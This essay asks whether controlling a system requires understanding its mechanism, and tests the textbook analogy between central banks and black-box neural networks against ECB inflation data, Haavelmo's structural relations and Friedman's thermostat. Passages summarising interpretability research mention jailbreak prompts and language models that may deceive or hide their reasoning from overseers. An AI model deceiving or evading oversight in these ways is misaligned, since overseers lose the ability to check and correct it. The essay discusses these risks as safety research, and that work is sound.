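# Must We Understand a System to Control It? The Monetary Policy Analogy for Black-Box Models

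## The argument and its terms

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the causes of a model's decisions. The word also refers to research that tries to increase it. A loan applicant may have a legal right to know why a program rejected the application, and a doctor may distrust a diagnosis given without reasons. People also want interpretable models for the sake of control, on the view that they can reliably steer or repair a complicated system only if they know how it works inside. One argument for this view compares an AI system to an economy and its engineers to a central bank, which steers prices by setting interest rates.

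*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook that grew out of a course at the University of Tübingen, opens its chapter on explainability with the monetary policy analogy. A central bank sets official interest rates, which affect bank rates, exchange rates and asset prices, and eventually the prices of domestic and imported goods. The process is intricate, and the chapter includes a European Central Bank diagram of it. New situations keep arising, including shocks outside the bank's control, and the market's history is too short for the bank to rely on experience alone. To control the system, the authors write, it is "essential to know what is happening in the system".

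The chapter then turns to black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose mechanism they do not understand. Its example is a self-driving car that follows the road in one case but not in another, for reasons nobody can state exactly. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that people cannot control such a system precisely, and so cannot fix it when it malfunctions.

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

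1. A controller steers a system by using knowledge of its mechanism.
2. New shocks keep coming.
3. The record of past cases is too short to cover them.
4. So control needs understanding of the mechanism.
5. Nobody understands the mechanism of a learned black box, such as the network that drives a car.
6. So nobody can control it precisely or repair it.

Steps 2 and 3 show that experience is an incomplete guide. Step 4 follows only if experience and knowledge of the mechanism are the only guides available, which the passage assumes but does not state. Steps 1 to 3 do not exclude a controller that watches the outcome and corrects each error as it appears. Step 4 is also about control in general, while step 6 denies only *precise* control and then treats repair as impossible without it. But an engineer might restore the right behaviour by retraining the car's network on more pictures of the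 kind of road it missed, without ever learning why it went wrong.

### The basic terms

Much of the argument's plausibility depends on how one reads its main words, so they need fixed meanings.

- *Control* is acting on a system so that a chosen outcome reaches a target and stays near it. Example: a central bank keeps inflation close to 2 per cent a year.
- A *mechanism* consists of the parts of a system and the causal links by which an action produces its effect. Example: a higher policy rate makes loans dearer, households borrow and spend less, and shops raise prices more slowly.
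- An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as opposed to watching it vary by itself. Example: an engineer covers a car's left camera to see what the car does, instead of searching old recordings for days when the lens was dirty.
- A *shock* is a disturbance from outside the system that the controller neither chose nor foresaw. Example: a war doubles the price of oil.
- A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a learned system was trained on and those it meets in use. Example: a car trained only on dry roads drives into snow.

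The controller is whatever chooses the actions, such as a central bank, a thermostat, a driver, an engineer or a program. Understanding means that a person knows a mechanism well enough to predict what changing a part of it would do.

That last clause ties understanding to intervention. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use a definition from the philosophy of science on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Someone who knows many such facts about a system's parts knows where to intervene to change its behavior. This is why Millière and Buckner hold that mechanistic explanations reveal ways to manipulate and control a system that mere descriptions of regularities do not. Their point supports step 1 but leaves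 open whether there are other ways to control a system.

The analogy pairs shocks in the economy with distribution shift in the learned system, which overlap but are not the same. A sudden snowstorm is a shock to any driver, but it involves no distribution shift for a network whose training included thousands of snowstorms. Mucsányi and colleagues worry about distribution shift. They write that learned models work well when they have enough data, suitable built-in assumptions and new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases, but usually work much worse when conditions change. They describe an image classifier that recognises cars by the highway in the background. It scores well as long as cars and highways appear together, but it can fail badly on a car parked in a field.

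### How a network is trained, and why it is opaque

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a simple self-driving car, the network's input is the brightness of each camera pixel. The program multiplies these values by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this through many layers to produce a steering angle. Before training, the weights are random, so the angle is useless.

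Training changes the weights by a rule that fits on one line:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. Suppose a toy network has a single weight of 0.8, which multiplies its input. For an input of 2, the network outputs 1.6. The correct output in the training example is 2, so the squared error is 0.16. The slope of the error is 2 × (1.6 − 2) × 2 = −1.6, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight becomes 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.88. The network then outputs 1.76, and the squared error falls to about 0.06.

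Training a large model does this for billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as roughly the product of one straightforward optimization step, repeated many times with a hard-to-imagine amount of computation. Engineers choose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the individual weights or writes a rule such as "steer towards the gap between the white lines". If the trained network contains something like that rule, it is because the rule reduced the error.

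The resulting opacity comes from the lack of a description at a level a person can use, not from secrecy. Anyone who holds the file can print every weight and recompute every step. If a house-price formula adds 2,000 for each square metre and subtracts 500 for each minute's walk to the station, a reader sees immediately what one more square metre does. In a deep network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the input and on many other weights. A person can alter an input, run the network again and compare the two outputs, but as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, this gives no good intuition of what changed in between. According to Millière and Buckner, even a complete mathematical description of a language model, written as one giant function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

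One source of the difficulty is superposition. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei explains that most single neurons, the small units that make up the layers, respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because this lets the model express more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei heads, found a way to separate out combinations of neurons that each match one recognisable concept. They identified more than 30 million of these in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion or more. The researchers could also follow some short chains of reasoning. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates its concept of Dallas, then Texas, then Austin.

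So step 5 is true only to a degree. People understand parts of some networks, but far less than the whole of any large one.

### Helpful, necessary, sufficient

The textbook passage conflates three claims about understanding and control. According to its first sentence, if we understand a system well, we can use it to control something, which makes understanding *sufficient* for control. A few lines later, the passage calls knowledge of the system "essential", which makes it *necessary*. The example of a central bank consulting its knowledge of the economy supports at least the modest claim that understanding *helps*.

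The conclusion about the car does not follow if understanding a system is only sufficient for controlling it. Even if whoever understands the system can control it, and nobody understands this network, someone may still be able to control it by other means. Steps 4 and 6 require the claim that understanding is necessary for control.

It is also doubtful that understanding a system is enough to control it. Astronomers understand eclipses well enough to predict them to the second, but they can't change when one happens. Control also requires a way to influence the system that is strong and fast enough. A central bank has this in its interest rate, which may be why the textbook's first sentence sounds so natural.

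The three claims are tested by different evidence. A single clear case of people reliably controlling something they did not understand would refute the claim that control always requires understanding. It would not refute the claim that understanding helps, which would require evidence that people with the knowledge do no better than people without it. A defender of necessity can also limit the claim to particular kinds of control. For example, they could say that a car can stay in its lane on ordinary days without anyone understanding its network, but that nobody can vouch for its behaviour on every road without such understanding.

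Mucsányi and colleagues make a similar retreat a few pages later. They accept that people may not need an explanation when errors have no significant consequences, or when long study and real use have earned a system enough trust, even if it is imperfect. Earlier writers had given postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Mucsányi and colleagues partly disagree about aircraft. They say the aviation company must be in control of every situation that might arise and that explanations are great tools for this, which is a weaker claim than calling them "essential".

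It also matters whose understanding the argument calls for. A central bank both studies the economy and sets the rate, so it is easy to treat the one who understands and the one who acts as a single party. With a self-driving car, these roles are separate. The program steers but understands nothing in the sense used here. Engineers train and repair the program, a regulator decides whether it may use public roads, and the passenger only wants to reach a destination. If the car leaves the road, the program has failed to control it. Step 6 concerns the engineers' failure to control the program, which occurs when they cannot stop this from happening again. The engineers occupy the central bank's place in the analogy.

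A claim that "control needs understanding" might therefore mean that the passenger must understand the network, that the engineer must, or only that somebody must have understood it at some time. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly hold that whether a system needs an explanation depends on who is asking. A person who does not develop software for the post office, for example, does not need to know how the sorting works.

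### Similar appeals from AI laboratories

Amodei argues at length in his essay that opacity makes models harder to control. Because developers do not understand their models' internal mechanisms, he says, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. They can find a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model into giving up dangerous information, only by trying prompts until one works, whereas looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. Amodei compares the goal to a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of faults before a model's release. He also gives a reason that the textbook passage lacks, which is that outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model tends to deceive, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists.

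Amodei mostly claims that understanding helps. He writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. A footnote uses the economy to make the opposite point from the textbook's. It lists economies, along with snowflakes and human brain development, among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, "at the level of principles but not in detail". If that is right, the central bank is an example of control with partial understanding, and the textbook's comparison requires less understanding of neural networks than intended.

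Amodei's reasoning in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), comes closer to steps 2 to 4. He argues that knowing the mechanism would in principle let one deduce what a model might do in a situation that nobody can test directly. A watch may tick normally while a worn part inside makes it likely to stop next month, and opening the case can reveal this. Still, he presents interpretability as one of several independent safeguards, alongside better training, monitoring in use and legislation.

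Pachocki's essay of September 2026 starts from the same ignorance but reaches a different conclusion. Pachocki writes that the overall action of these systems evades a description that people can fully understand, and that the fundamental challenge is that models meet situations increasingly unlike those of their training. The textbook's worry about new situations therefore still applies, even though models are much stronger than they were in 2023. The textbook infers that understanding must come first. Pachocki, however, sees little prospect of a satisfactory theory of generalization soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, and concludes that for now being able to check models empirically matters even more than the techniques for training them to behave well.

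Two days before that essay appeared, VandeHei and Allen (2026) made the whole argument in one line of *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios. They wrote that the developers admit they cannot fully control their AI *because* they do not fully understand it. The columnists supplied the "because" themselves, and the people they quote make narrower claims, for instance that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they can with ordinary software.

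Some of the researchers best placed to supply full understanding have adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards problems it could help to solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey still maintains that present-day safety work needs interpretability, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is also a claim that understanding is necessary, but the understanding it requires is partial, enough to catch a particular kind of misbehaviour.

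## How a central bank moves prices, and how well it knows the mechanism

The central bank in the textbook's analogy is the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. It aims for consumer price inflation of 2 per cent a year over the medium term. In their caption to the ECB's diagram, Mucsányi and colleagues write that controlling prices requires "fine-grained control". A version of the diagram appears on the ECB's *Transmission mechanism of monetary policy* web page, where the bank warns that the delays are "long, variable and uncertain", which makes the precise effect of its actions difficult to predict.

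### From the official rate to the shops

The chain begins with the interest rate the ECB charges commercial banks. The ECB can fully determine this rate because the banks need central bank money and only the central bank can issue it. Money-market rates, at which banks and other large institutions lend to one another for short periods, follow directly. Rates on ordinary loans and deposits follow less directly, because each bank sets its own. If a bank passes on all of a quarter-point rise, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of 200,000 euros pays 500 euros more a year.

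Expectations can move other rates before the ECB acts. The rate on a ten-year loan depends partly on where lenders think short-term rates will be over those ten years, so a hint of future rises may be enough to push it up. Expectations of inflation matter too, because firms and workers who trust the ECB to keep inflation near its target have no need to raise prices or demand higher wages as a precaution.

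Rate changes also affect share prices, house prices and the exchange rate. A household whose shares have lost value may spend less, and a firm whose property has lost value can offer less security for a loan. A rise in rates usually strengthens the euro, which makes imports cheaper. When the euro rises from 1.10 to 1.11 dollars, for example, the price of a 100-dollar barrel of oil falls from 90.91 to 90.09 euros.

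When interest rates rise, credit becomes more expensive and often harder to get. Households put off buying cars on credit, and firms put off buying machines. Banks may also lend less, because higher rates make borrowers more likely to default, and banks with little capital find it harder to raise money elsewhere. Low rates can have the opposite effect. They raise asset values and lead investors to seek higher returns, and banks may then lower their lending standards.

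Higher rates reduce consumption and investment. When demand falls relative to what firms can supply, firms have less room to raise prices and workers less power to win higher wages, so prices rise more slowly.

The diagram also marks five kinds of shock outside the ECB's control: changes in risk premia (the extra return investors want for holding risky assets), bank capital, the global economy, fiscal policy and commodity prices. These shocks enter the chain at different points. For example, a gas shortage raises heating bills without passing through interest rates, while a tax cut can raise demand while the ECB is trying to restrain it.

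The diagram is enough to predict which way a rate rise will push prices. But a central bank aiming for 2 per cent inflation also needs to know how far prices will move and when, and the diagram doesn't show either.

### How large the effect is, and how long it takes

The effect is hard to measure because the ECB raises rates when it expects high inflation. High rates and high inflation therefore often appear together in the data, which can make rate rises look like a cause of inflation. To avoid this mistake, economists look for rate changes that resemble an intervention. They often record how market interest rates move in a short window around an ECB announcement, when little else is likely to move them. They treat that movement as the part of the decision that investors had not expected, then track output and prices over the following months and years.

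Bobasu, Ciccarelli and Notarpietro, in *Monetary policy transmission*, a reference guide that the ECB published in 2025, set the results of hundreds of such analyses beside the models that central banks in the European Union use. Their standard case is an unexpected rise of 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point. The published estimates give these effects at the peak:

| | Average | Median | Average, corrected | Median, corrected |
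|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, after two years | −0.25% | −0.15% | −0.14% | −0.08% |
| Price level, after four years | −0.18% | −0.11% | −0.08% | −0.05% |

Correcting for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals prefer clear, strong results to weak ones, removes more than half of the estimated effect on prices. Suppose a central bank wants prices in four years to be 1 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. If effects grow in proportion to the rate change, it needs a surprise rate rise of about 1.4 percentage points by the uncorrected average, but 5 points by the corrected median.

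The central banks' own models broadly match the uncorrected averages, though they tend to show a larger effect on inflation. If the correction is right, the models probably overstate the effect of a rate rise on prices.

Estimates of the delay vary just as widely. Zlobins (2025), in *Monetary Policy Transmission in the Euro Area*, found that a surprise rate change has its full effect on output and headline inflation, which covers all consumer prices, after 12 to 18 months, much sooner than the four years in the reference guide. The full effect on core inflation, which excludes energy and food, took more than two years. Zlobins also reviews studies based on daily records, in which consumption in Spain reacted strongly within a quarter and card spending in Germany reacted most after two months. A US study, however, found no significant response in the overall price index for the first three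 years. Milton Friedman wrote in 1961 of "a lag that is both long and variable", and the ECB still described the lags as uncertain in its May 2023 policy statement.

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how people behave. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models derive spending from the assumption that households and firms plan ahead and make the best choice available. Economists fit the equations of "semi-structural" models more closely to past data. Bobasu and colleagues found that a rate rise acts early and sharply in DSGE models, but gradually and persistently in semi-structural ones.

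Some of this difference comes from a single number, which measures how willing households are to postpone spending when saving pays better. Many DSGE models set it at 1, which means that if the interest rate after inflation rises by one point, households plan to spend less now and more later, so that their consumption grows one point a year faster. In a semi-structural model at the Bank of France, the estimate is about 0.06. Both kinds of model inform real decisions, yet they differ by a factor of about 17 on one of the basic links in the diagram.

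Much of the remaining spread comes from assumptions about the central bank itself. After the surprise rise, the interest rate in each model follows a rule, and the modellers had chosen different rules. Bobasu and colleagues ran the models again with a common one:

new rate = 0.87 × last quarter's rate + 0.13 × [normal rate + 1.7 × (inflation − target)] + 0.1 × output growth

If inflation goes one point above target and stays there, this rule raises the rate by 0.13 × 1.7, or about 0.22 points, in the first quarter, and eventually by 1.7 points. When all the models used the same rule, their results for inflation and output were much closer. So the effect of a rate rise depends on what people expect the central bank to do next. This makes the central bank's usual response part of the mechanism. That is one source of the Lucas critique, the warning that relations in past data may change when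 policy does.

The effect also varies by country, industry and level of inflation. According to Bobasu and colleagues, output responds somewhat more strongly in Germany than in the other large euro countries, and construction and manufacturing respond more than services. Prices respond more when inflation is already high, because firms then revise their prices more often.

Uncertainty seems to weaken the effect of monetary policy. Falconio and Schumacher (2025), in *Economic uncertainty weakens monetary policy transmission*, compared the effects of surprise rate cuts of one percentage point in the most and least uncertain tenths of the months since 2002. They measured uncertainty by the spread of plausible outcomes for industrial production. In uncertain times, the peak effect on inflation was about 9 basis points smaller, and they could not distinguish it from zero. The peak effect on unemployment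 was about 17 basis points smaller. They suggest that a central bank may need to act more forcefully in such times to get the same result. But the most uncertain tenth of their data covers only 28 months, most of them probably from a few crises, so these figures are a rough guide.

Zlobins's data support the textbook's third step, that the record of past cases is too short. They cover 262 months, many of them affected by a banking crisis, a debt crisis or a pandemic. The short record also limits what the ECB can know about the mechanism, because the numbers in its models come from that record. Its staff can predict the direction of the effect with some confidence, its size within a wide range, and its timing only loosely. The textbook's example of control through understanding therefore involves only partial understanding, as Amodei's footnote on economies suggested.

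### The inflation surge of 2021–22

A severe test of this knowledge came at the end of 2021. In December, staff at the ECB and the euro countries' national central banks projected that inflation would average 3.2 per cent in 2022 and 1.8 per cent in both 2023 and 2024. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Inflation reached 10.6 per cent that October and averaged 8.4 per cent over the year, followed by 5.4 per cent in 2023 and 2.4 per cent in 2024.

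The projections were already going wrong before the war. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) reported that inflation in the first quarter of 2022 was 2.0 percentage points higher than staff had projected a quarter earlier, the largest one-quarter-ahead error since the projections began in 1998. In *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025) calculated that inflation at the end of 2022 was 8 percentage points away from the December 2021 projection.

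To make a projection of this kind, staff first assume a path for oil and gas prices, usually taken from futures markets, and then use models to work out what consumer prices will do. An error in either the assumed energy prices or the model will make the projection wrong, even if the other is correct.

Most of the error was of the first kind. In the last quarter of 2021, wholesale gas cost 540 per cent more than a year earlier and wholesale electricity 390 per cent more. These increases were about four times the largest of the previous 15 years, and futures prices had not implied them. Chahad and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the recent errors to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy. In the first quarter of 2022, energy accounted for 1.6 points of the 2.0-point error. Using a different model and a longer period, Angelini and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the inflation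 error to unexpected energy and food prices.

The rest shows what the models had missed about the mechanism. Higher wholesale electricity prices had historically taken three to twelve months to reach consumers, but in some countries they now did so almost at once. Staff had also used the oil price as a stand-in for the gas price, because the two had always moved closely together until they diverged in 2021. Chahad and colleagues point out that the measured "energy" error may include some of the faster pass-through, so errors from bad inputs can't be cleanly separated from errors from bad models.

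Other links had hardly appeared in the earlier data. Arce (2024) found that an indicator of supply bottlenecks, such as shortages of parts, had no significant influence on inflation before the pandemic but became a key driver afterwards. A modeller in 2019 would have had little statistical reason to include it. However, Arce found no sign of a lasting change in how energy price shocks reach consumers, which suggests that parts of the mechanism had stayed the same.

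In its later review of one-quarter-ahead projections, the ECB found that energy and other assumptions explained a shrinking share of the errors as the surge went on during 2022, while bottlenecks and the reopening of the economy after the pandemic became more important. The ECB (2024) noted that several of the shocks were outside the historical distributions, which severely limited extrapolation from the past.

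The ECB's forecast errors for the last quarter of 2021 were about as large as those of the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England for their own economies, and private forecasters did no better. Lane (2024) wrote in *The 2021-2022 inflation surges and the monetary policy response* that the scale and persistence of the surge surprised central bankers, outside experts and markets. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, found in his 2024 review of forecasting at the Bank of England that other forecasters had made comparable errors, though he also criticised the Bank's outdated software and the shortcomings of its main model.

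The surge supports the textbook's premise that past experience is an unsafe guide when shocks are new. It also weakens the textbook's case for relying on knowledge of the mechanism when experience runs out. Lane (2024), the ECB's chief economist, observes in *Monetary policy under uncertainty* that forecasting models embed economic relations "based on historical regularities". He adds that changes in how shocks reached prices made the surge larger and more persistent. The models failed when the shocks went beyond the historical record on which they were built.

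### How inflation came down

The ECB first raised rates in July 2022, about a year after inflation had passed 2 per cent. The projections may have contributed to the delay, since they had shown inflation falling back below target by itself. By September 2023 the ECB had raised its policy rate from −0.5 to 4 per cent. It held the rate there for nine months, then lowered it to 2 per cent between June 2024 and June 2025.

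Nobody knew at first how strongly these rises would work. In February 2023, seven months after they began, Lane (2023) said in *The euro area hiking cycle* that only a limited part of their effect on inflation was visible because of the lags. He said the ECB would have to keep reviewing how far to raise rates because the transmission mechanism was uncertain.

It managed this uncertainty by relying less on its main projection. From March 2023 it told the public that its decisions would depend on the outlook for inflation in light of new data, the course of underlying inflation, and how strongly its policy was working. Underlying inflation is an estimate of where inflation will settle once temporary disturbances have passed. To judge the strength of policy, staff tracked what banks paid for funds, what they charged for loans and how much they lent. They also asked banks whether they were tightening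 lending standards and firms whether they could get credit. This is close to feedback control, in which the controller observes the outcome and adjusts its actions.

Even so, the bank's partial knowledge of the mechanism was useful. Staff knew that rate rises act through bank lending, so by watching lending they could tell whether policy was taking hold long before prices responded. They also knew that energy costs and bottlenecks had affected the usual measures of underlying inflation, so they built versions that filtered these out. The filtered measures peaked at a lower level, which suggested that less of the inflation would last, something a controller who looked only at the headline figure would have missed.

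Zlobins estimates that the ECB's rate rises of 2022–23 lowered inflation much more than rises in earlier cycles did, while output reacted about as much as before. Based on simulations, he suggests that this happened because firms were changing their prices more often and because the ECB's forceful response kept people from expecting high inflation to continue. Bobasu and colleagues likewise conclude that inflation could come down without pushing the euro area into recession. The ECB set its rates before these explanations were available, without knowing that each rise would lower inflation more than usual.

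It is harder to say how much of the fall in inflation the ECB caused. Inflation peaked in October 2022, only three months after the first rate rise. Even if rate rises take only 12 to 18 months to have their full effect, which is Zlobins's shorter estimate, they can have done little by then, except perhaps by steadying expectations. Much of the early fall must have come from energy prices, which dropped as the shock passed. The later fall, especially in services, is better evidence that the policy worked.

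Inflation averaged 2.1 per cent in 2025, and the projections were accurate again. Despite that year's trade disputes, successive projections of the annual figure were off by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The models worked well as long as no large shock hit energy prices.

### The energy shock of 2026

Such a shock came at the end of February 2026, when strikes between the United States, Israel and Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. In September 2025, the ECB (2025) had projected that inflation would average 1.7 per cent in 2026. Inflation was slightly below 2 per cent when the war began and 3.2 per cent in May. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) put the average at 3.0 per cent for 2026 and 2.3 per cent for 2027.

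The same document says that staff are revising their models after the errors of 2021–24. They are recalibrating how quickly energy costs pass into consumer prices and re-examining how wages, prices and expectations affect one another. They are also collecting more detailed data on energy markets, including oil refinery margins. Yet energy, which makes up less than a tenth of the price index, accounted for about 70 per cent of the short-term inflation error in the first quarter of 2026. Better knowledge of how oil prices affect consumers would not have helped anyone predict that the strait would close.

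ECB staff therefore published three alternative scenarios beside their main projection. Inflation in 2027 is 1.8 per cent in the mildest and 5.3 per cent in the most severe, which assumes a larger energy shock and a stronger reaction from wages and other prices. The ECB attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. With a range this wide, the bank can prepare several responses, but it is far from having the fine-grained control described in the textbook's caption.

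Economists also disagree about how far the experience of 2022 applies. Arce, Battistini and colleagues (2026), in *A tale of two energy crises*, list reasons to expect a milder outcome. Inflation was near target when the shock began, demand was weaker, and renewable sources now supply more of Europe's electricity, which weakens the link between electricity and gas prices. Their reasons for concern include that oil prices reach consumers faster than gas prices, and that people who remember the last surge may react sooner to a new one.

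The war had disrupted oil and gas supplies more than the invasion of Ukraine did, but by July prices had risen less. *Energy shock* (Demuth, Manu and Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) examines market buffers, demand and competition for shipments of liquefied gas as possible explanations. In the ECB's survey for the third quarter (ECB, 2026), professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7 per cent for the year but still 2.0 per cent in 2031, so confidence in the target appeared to be holding.

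In *ECB monetary policy amid shifts and breaks*, Alcidi and Angeloni (2026) argued in June that even a temporary energy shock now tends to cause broad and persistent inflation, and that prices were behaving much as they had after the 2022 crisis. The ECB's staff, by contrast, expected the knock-on effects to be smaller than last time. To signal when rates may need to rise, Alcidi and Angeloni suggest adding a simple rule of thumb to the existing ones, rather than building a more detailed model.

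## Why relations found in past data fail when something changes

ECB staff built their models on relations in past data, and some of those relations stopped holding in 2021–22. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) used a car to explain the danger of relying on such relations. Testers drive on a flat, dry road, press the accelerator to different depths and note the highest speed the car reaches at each. The resulting table is very accurate, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed.

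Haavelmo would still not recommend such tests to someone who wanted to understand cars, because the table leaves the car's inner mechanism "in complete mystery" and may fail as soon as any working part changes.

The example supports only part of the textbook's argument. The driver controls the speed without understanding the mechanism, so control under unchanged conditions does not require understanding. But nobody can tell from the table alone whether it will still work on a hill or with a worn engine.

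### Structural and derived relations

A structural relation still holds when other parts of the system change. Haavelmo called this property "autonomy", a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction are highly autonomous because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens to the others. A derived relation combines several others, so it is reliable only while all of them hold. The speed table is derived, since it depends on the engine, the tyres, the load, the wind and the road.

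The difference is one of degree. Haavelmo measures it by the share of the system's possible states in which the relation would still hold. Suppose the slope, wind, load, tyres and engine can each be either the same as in the tests or different, which gives 32 combinations. The speed table can be relied on in only one of them. A relation that describes the engine alone, such as how much power it gives at each throttle setting, can be relied on in the 16 where the engine is unchanged. A relation that combines engine and tyres can be relied on in the eight where both are unchanged. A combined relation is never more durable than any of the relations it is built from.

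Derived relations are easy to mistake for structural ones, because data often look simpler than the system that produced them. Haavelmo distinguishes the influence a factor could have from the influence it had in a particular data set. Slope can change a car's speed a great deal, but it has no influence in tests on a flat road. A statistician with data from only those tests would find that throttle predicts speed almost perfectly and would drop slope from the equation. The equation would then fail on the first hill, making it look as if the car had changed.

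No formal procedure reveals which relations are structural. Two equations can have the same form and fit the same data, although only one would survive a change of policy. Identifying that one requires assumptions about how things really work, and Haavelmo calls this task "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge". Understanding a mechanism therefore includes judging which past relations will last.

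### The car in numbers

Suppose this equation describes a car, with speed in kilometres per hour, throttle as a percentage of the pedal's travel and slope as a percentage:

speed = 2 × throttle − 10 × slope

On a flat road, a throttle of 50 gives 100 km/h. On a slope of 4, the same throttle gives 2 × 50 − 10 × 4 = 60 km/h. A driver who has only the flat-road table sets the throttle to 50 and slows down on the hill. He can then press harder until the speedometer shows 100, but he can't find the new setting in the table. A driver who knows the equation solves 100 = 2 × throttle − 40 and sets the throttle to 70 before the hill begins.

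Now a fault halves the engine factor from 2 to 1. Some of what the driver knew is still true:

| What the driver knew | After the fault |
|---|---|
| On the flat, throttle 50 gives 100 km/h | False: it gives 50 |
| To hold 100 km/h, set throttle to 50 + 5 × slope | False: on a slope of 4 this gives 30 km/h |
| Each point of throttle adds 2 km/h | False: it adds 1 |
| Each point of slope costs 10 km/h | Still true |

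The driver who knows each part of the equation needs only one new measurement. If throttle 50 now gives 50 km/h on the flat, the engine factor must be 1, and the corrected equation works on every hill again. Someone who memorised the rule in the second row without knowing where it came from has to find a new rule by trial and error on different slopes.

With the repaired equation, the driver can work out in advance that full throttle on a slope of 4 gives only 100 − 40 = 60 km/h. But understanding this does not enable the car to climb the hill at 100 km/h.

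In a real car, the numbers 2 and 10 would depend on gearing, weight and air resistance. Haavelmo accepts that any structural relation may follow from a more basic one. An engineer therefore needs only a relation that the likely changes don't affect, even if it isn't the most basic one.

### How a bank's own policy can mislead

Haavelmo then applies the idea to bank interest rates, using a simplified version of a theory by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Households put their savings in banks, and firms borrow from banks to invest. When banks lend more than they receive in deposits, the extra money pushes up prices. A higher interest rate encourages saving and discourages borrowing, so it slows the rise in prices.

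Then he supposes that the banks temporarily adopt a habit of raising the interest rate whenever their lending exceeds their deposits, to protect their reserves of ready money. Suppose each billion of excess lending in a year raises prices by 0.5 per cent, and the banks raise the rate by 0.25 points in response. With an excess of 4 billion, prices rise by 2 per cent and the rate by 1 point. With 2 billion, prices rise by 1 per cent and the rate by half a point. Year after year, prices rise by 2 per cent for every point the banks add to the interest rate.

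An economist who trusted this pattern would advise cutting rates to stop inflation, which would make inflation worse. The pattern is derived from both the effect of lending on prices and the banks' habit, so economists can't use it to predict what would happen if the banks acted differently. ECB economists face a similar problem when high rates and high inflation appear together in their data.

### Friedman's thermostat

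Good control can also make a real effect disappear from the data. Take the original car again, with an engine factor of 2, and a driver who holds exactly 100 km/h on a hilly road by setting throttle = 50 + 5 × slope:

| Slope | −4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Speed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A good driver keeps a car's speed constant by adjusting the pedal as the road changes. A passenger who watches only the pedal and the speedometer sees the throttle move from 30 to 80 while the speed stays the same, and may well conclude, wrongly, that the pedal does nothing.

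Economists know this as Friedman's thermostat. A good thermostat burns more fuel when it is cold outside and keeps the room at the same temperature all year. As *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) explains, an observer would find no correlation between the furnace setting and the indoor temperature, although the setting affects the temperature. Milton Friedman applied the comparison to the US Federal Reserve. In 1988 he had written that no major institution had so poor a record over so long a period, but in *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) he was glad to report that this was no longer true. Nick Rowe later popularised a version with a driver on a hilly road.

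This problem has come up in debates about inflation. A group of economists found that the usual indicators of monetary conditions, including money growth and spare capacity in the economy, were unrelated to US inflation. The Mercatus Center's *As Debate Rages, Simple Analogy Shows How Fed Controls Inflation* uses the car analogy to explain this finding. The Federal Reserve had kept inflation near 2 per cent since the early 1990s by offsetting disturbances, which removed the link from the data.

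Recording the slope as well would not help the passenger. Every equation of this form fits the drive perfectly, whatever number stands in place of *a*:

speed = 100 + *a* × (throttle − 50 − 5 × slope)

The driver's rule keeps the bracket at zero, so the table fits both the true equation, where *a* = 2, and the equation with *a* = 0, where neither the pedal nor the hill has any effect. A longer drive would only add more rows that fit both equations.

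For the same reason, the thermostat argument does not prove that a central bank controls inflation. Inflation would be stable if the bank controlled it very well, but also if interest rates had little effect and nothing much had disturbed prices. The argument shows only that a missing correlation is not evidence that the policy has no effect.

An observer can tell the two apart only when control fails or the driver deliberately departs from the rule. *Economic analogies furiously sleep in the collective unconscious* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Rowe suggests watching the car on a very steep hill. On a slope of 12 the driver needs a throttle of 110, but the pedal stops at 100, and the car slows to 80 km/h. Only *a* = 2 fits that observation. The steep hill stands for a slump in which a central bank has already cut interest rates to zero and can't cut them further. Alternatively, the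 driver can intervene by pressing the pedal 10 points further on a flat stretch. The speed then rises to 120, which tells the passenger the value of *a*, but the car is badly controlled for a minute.

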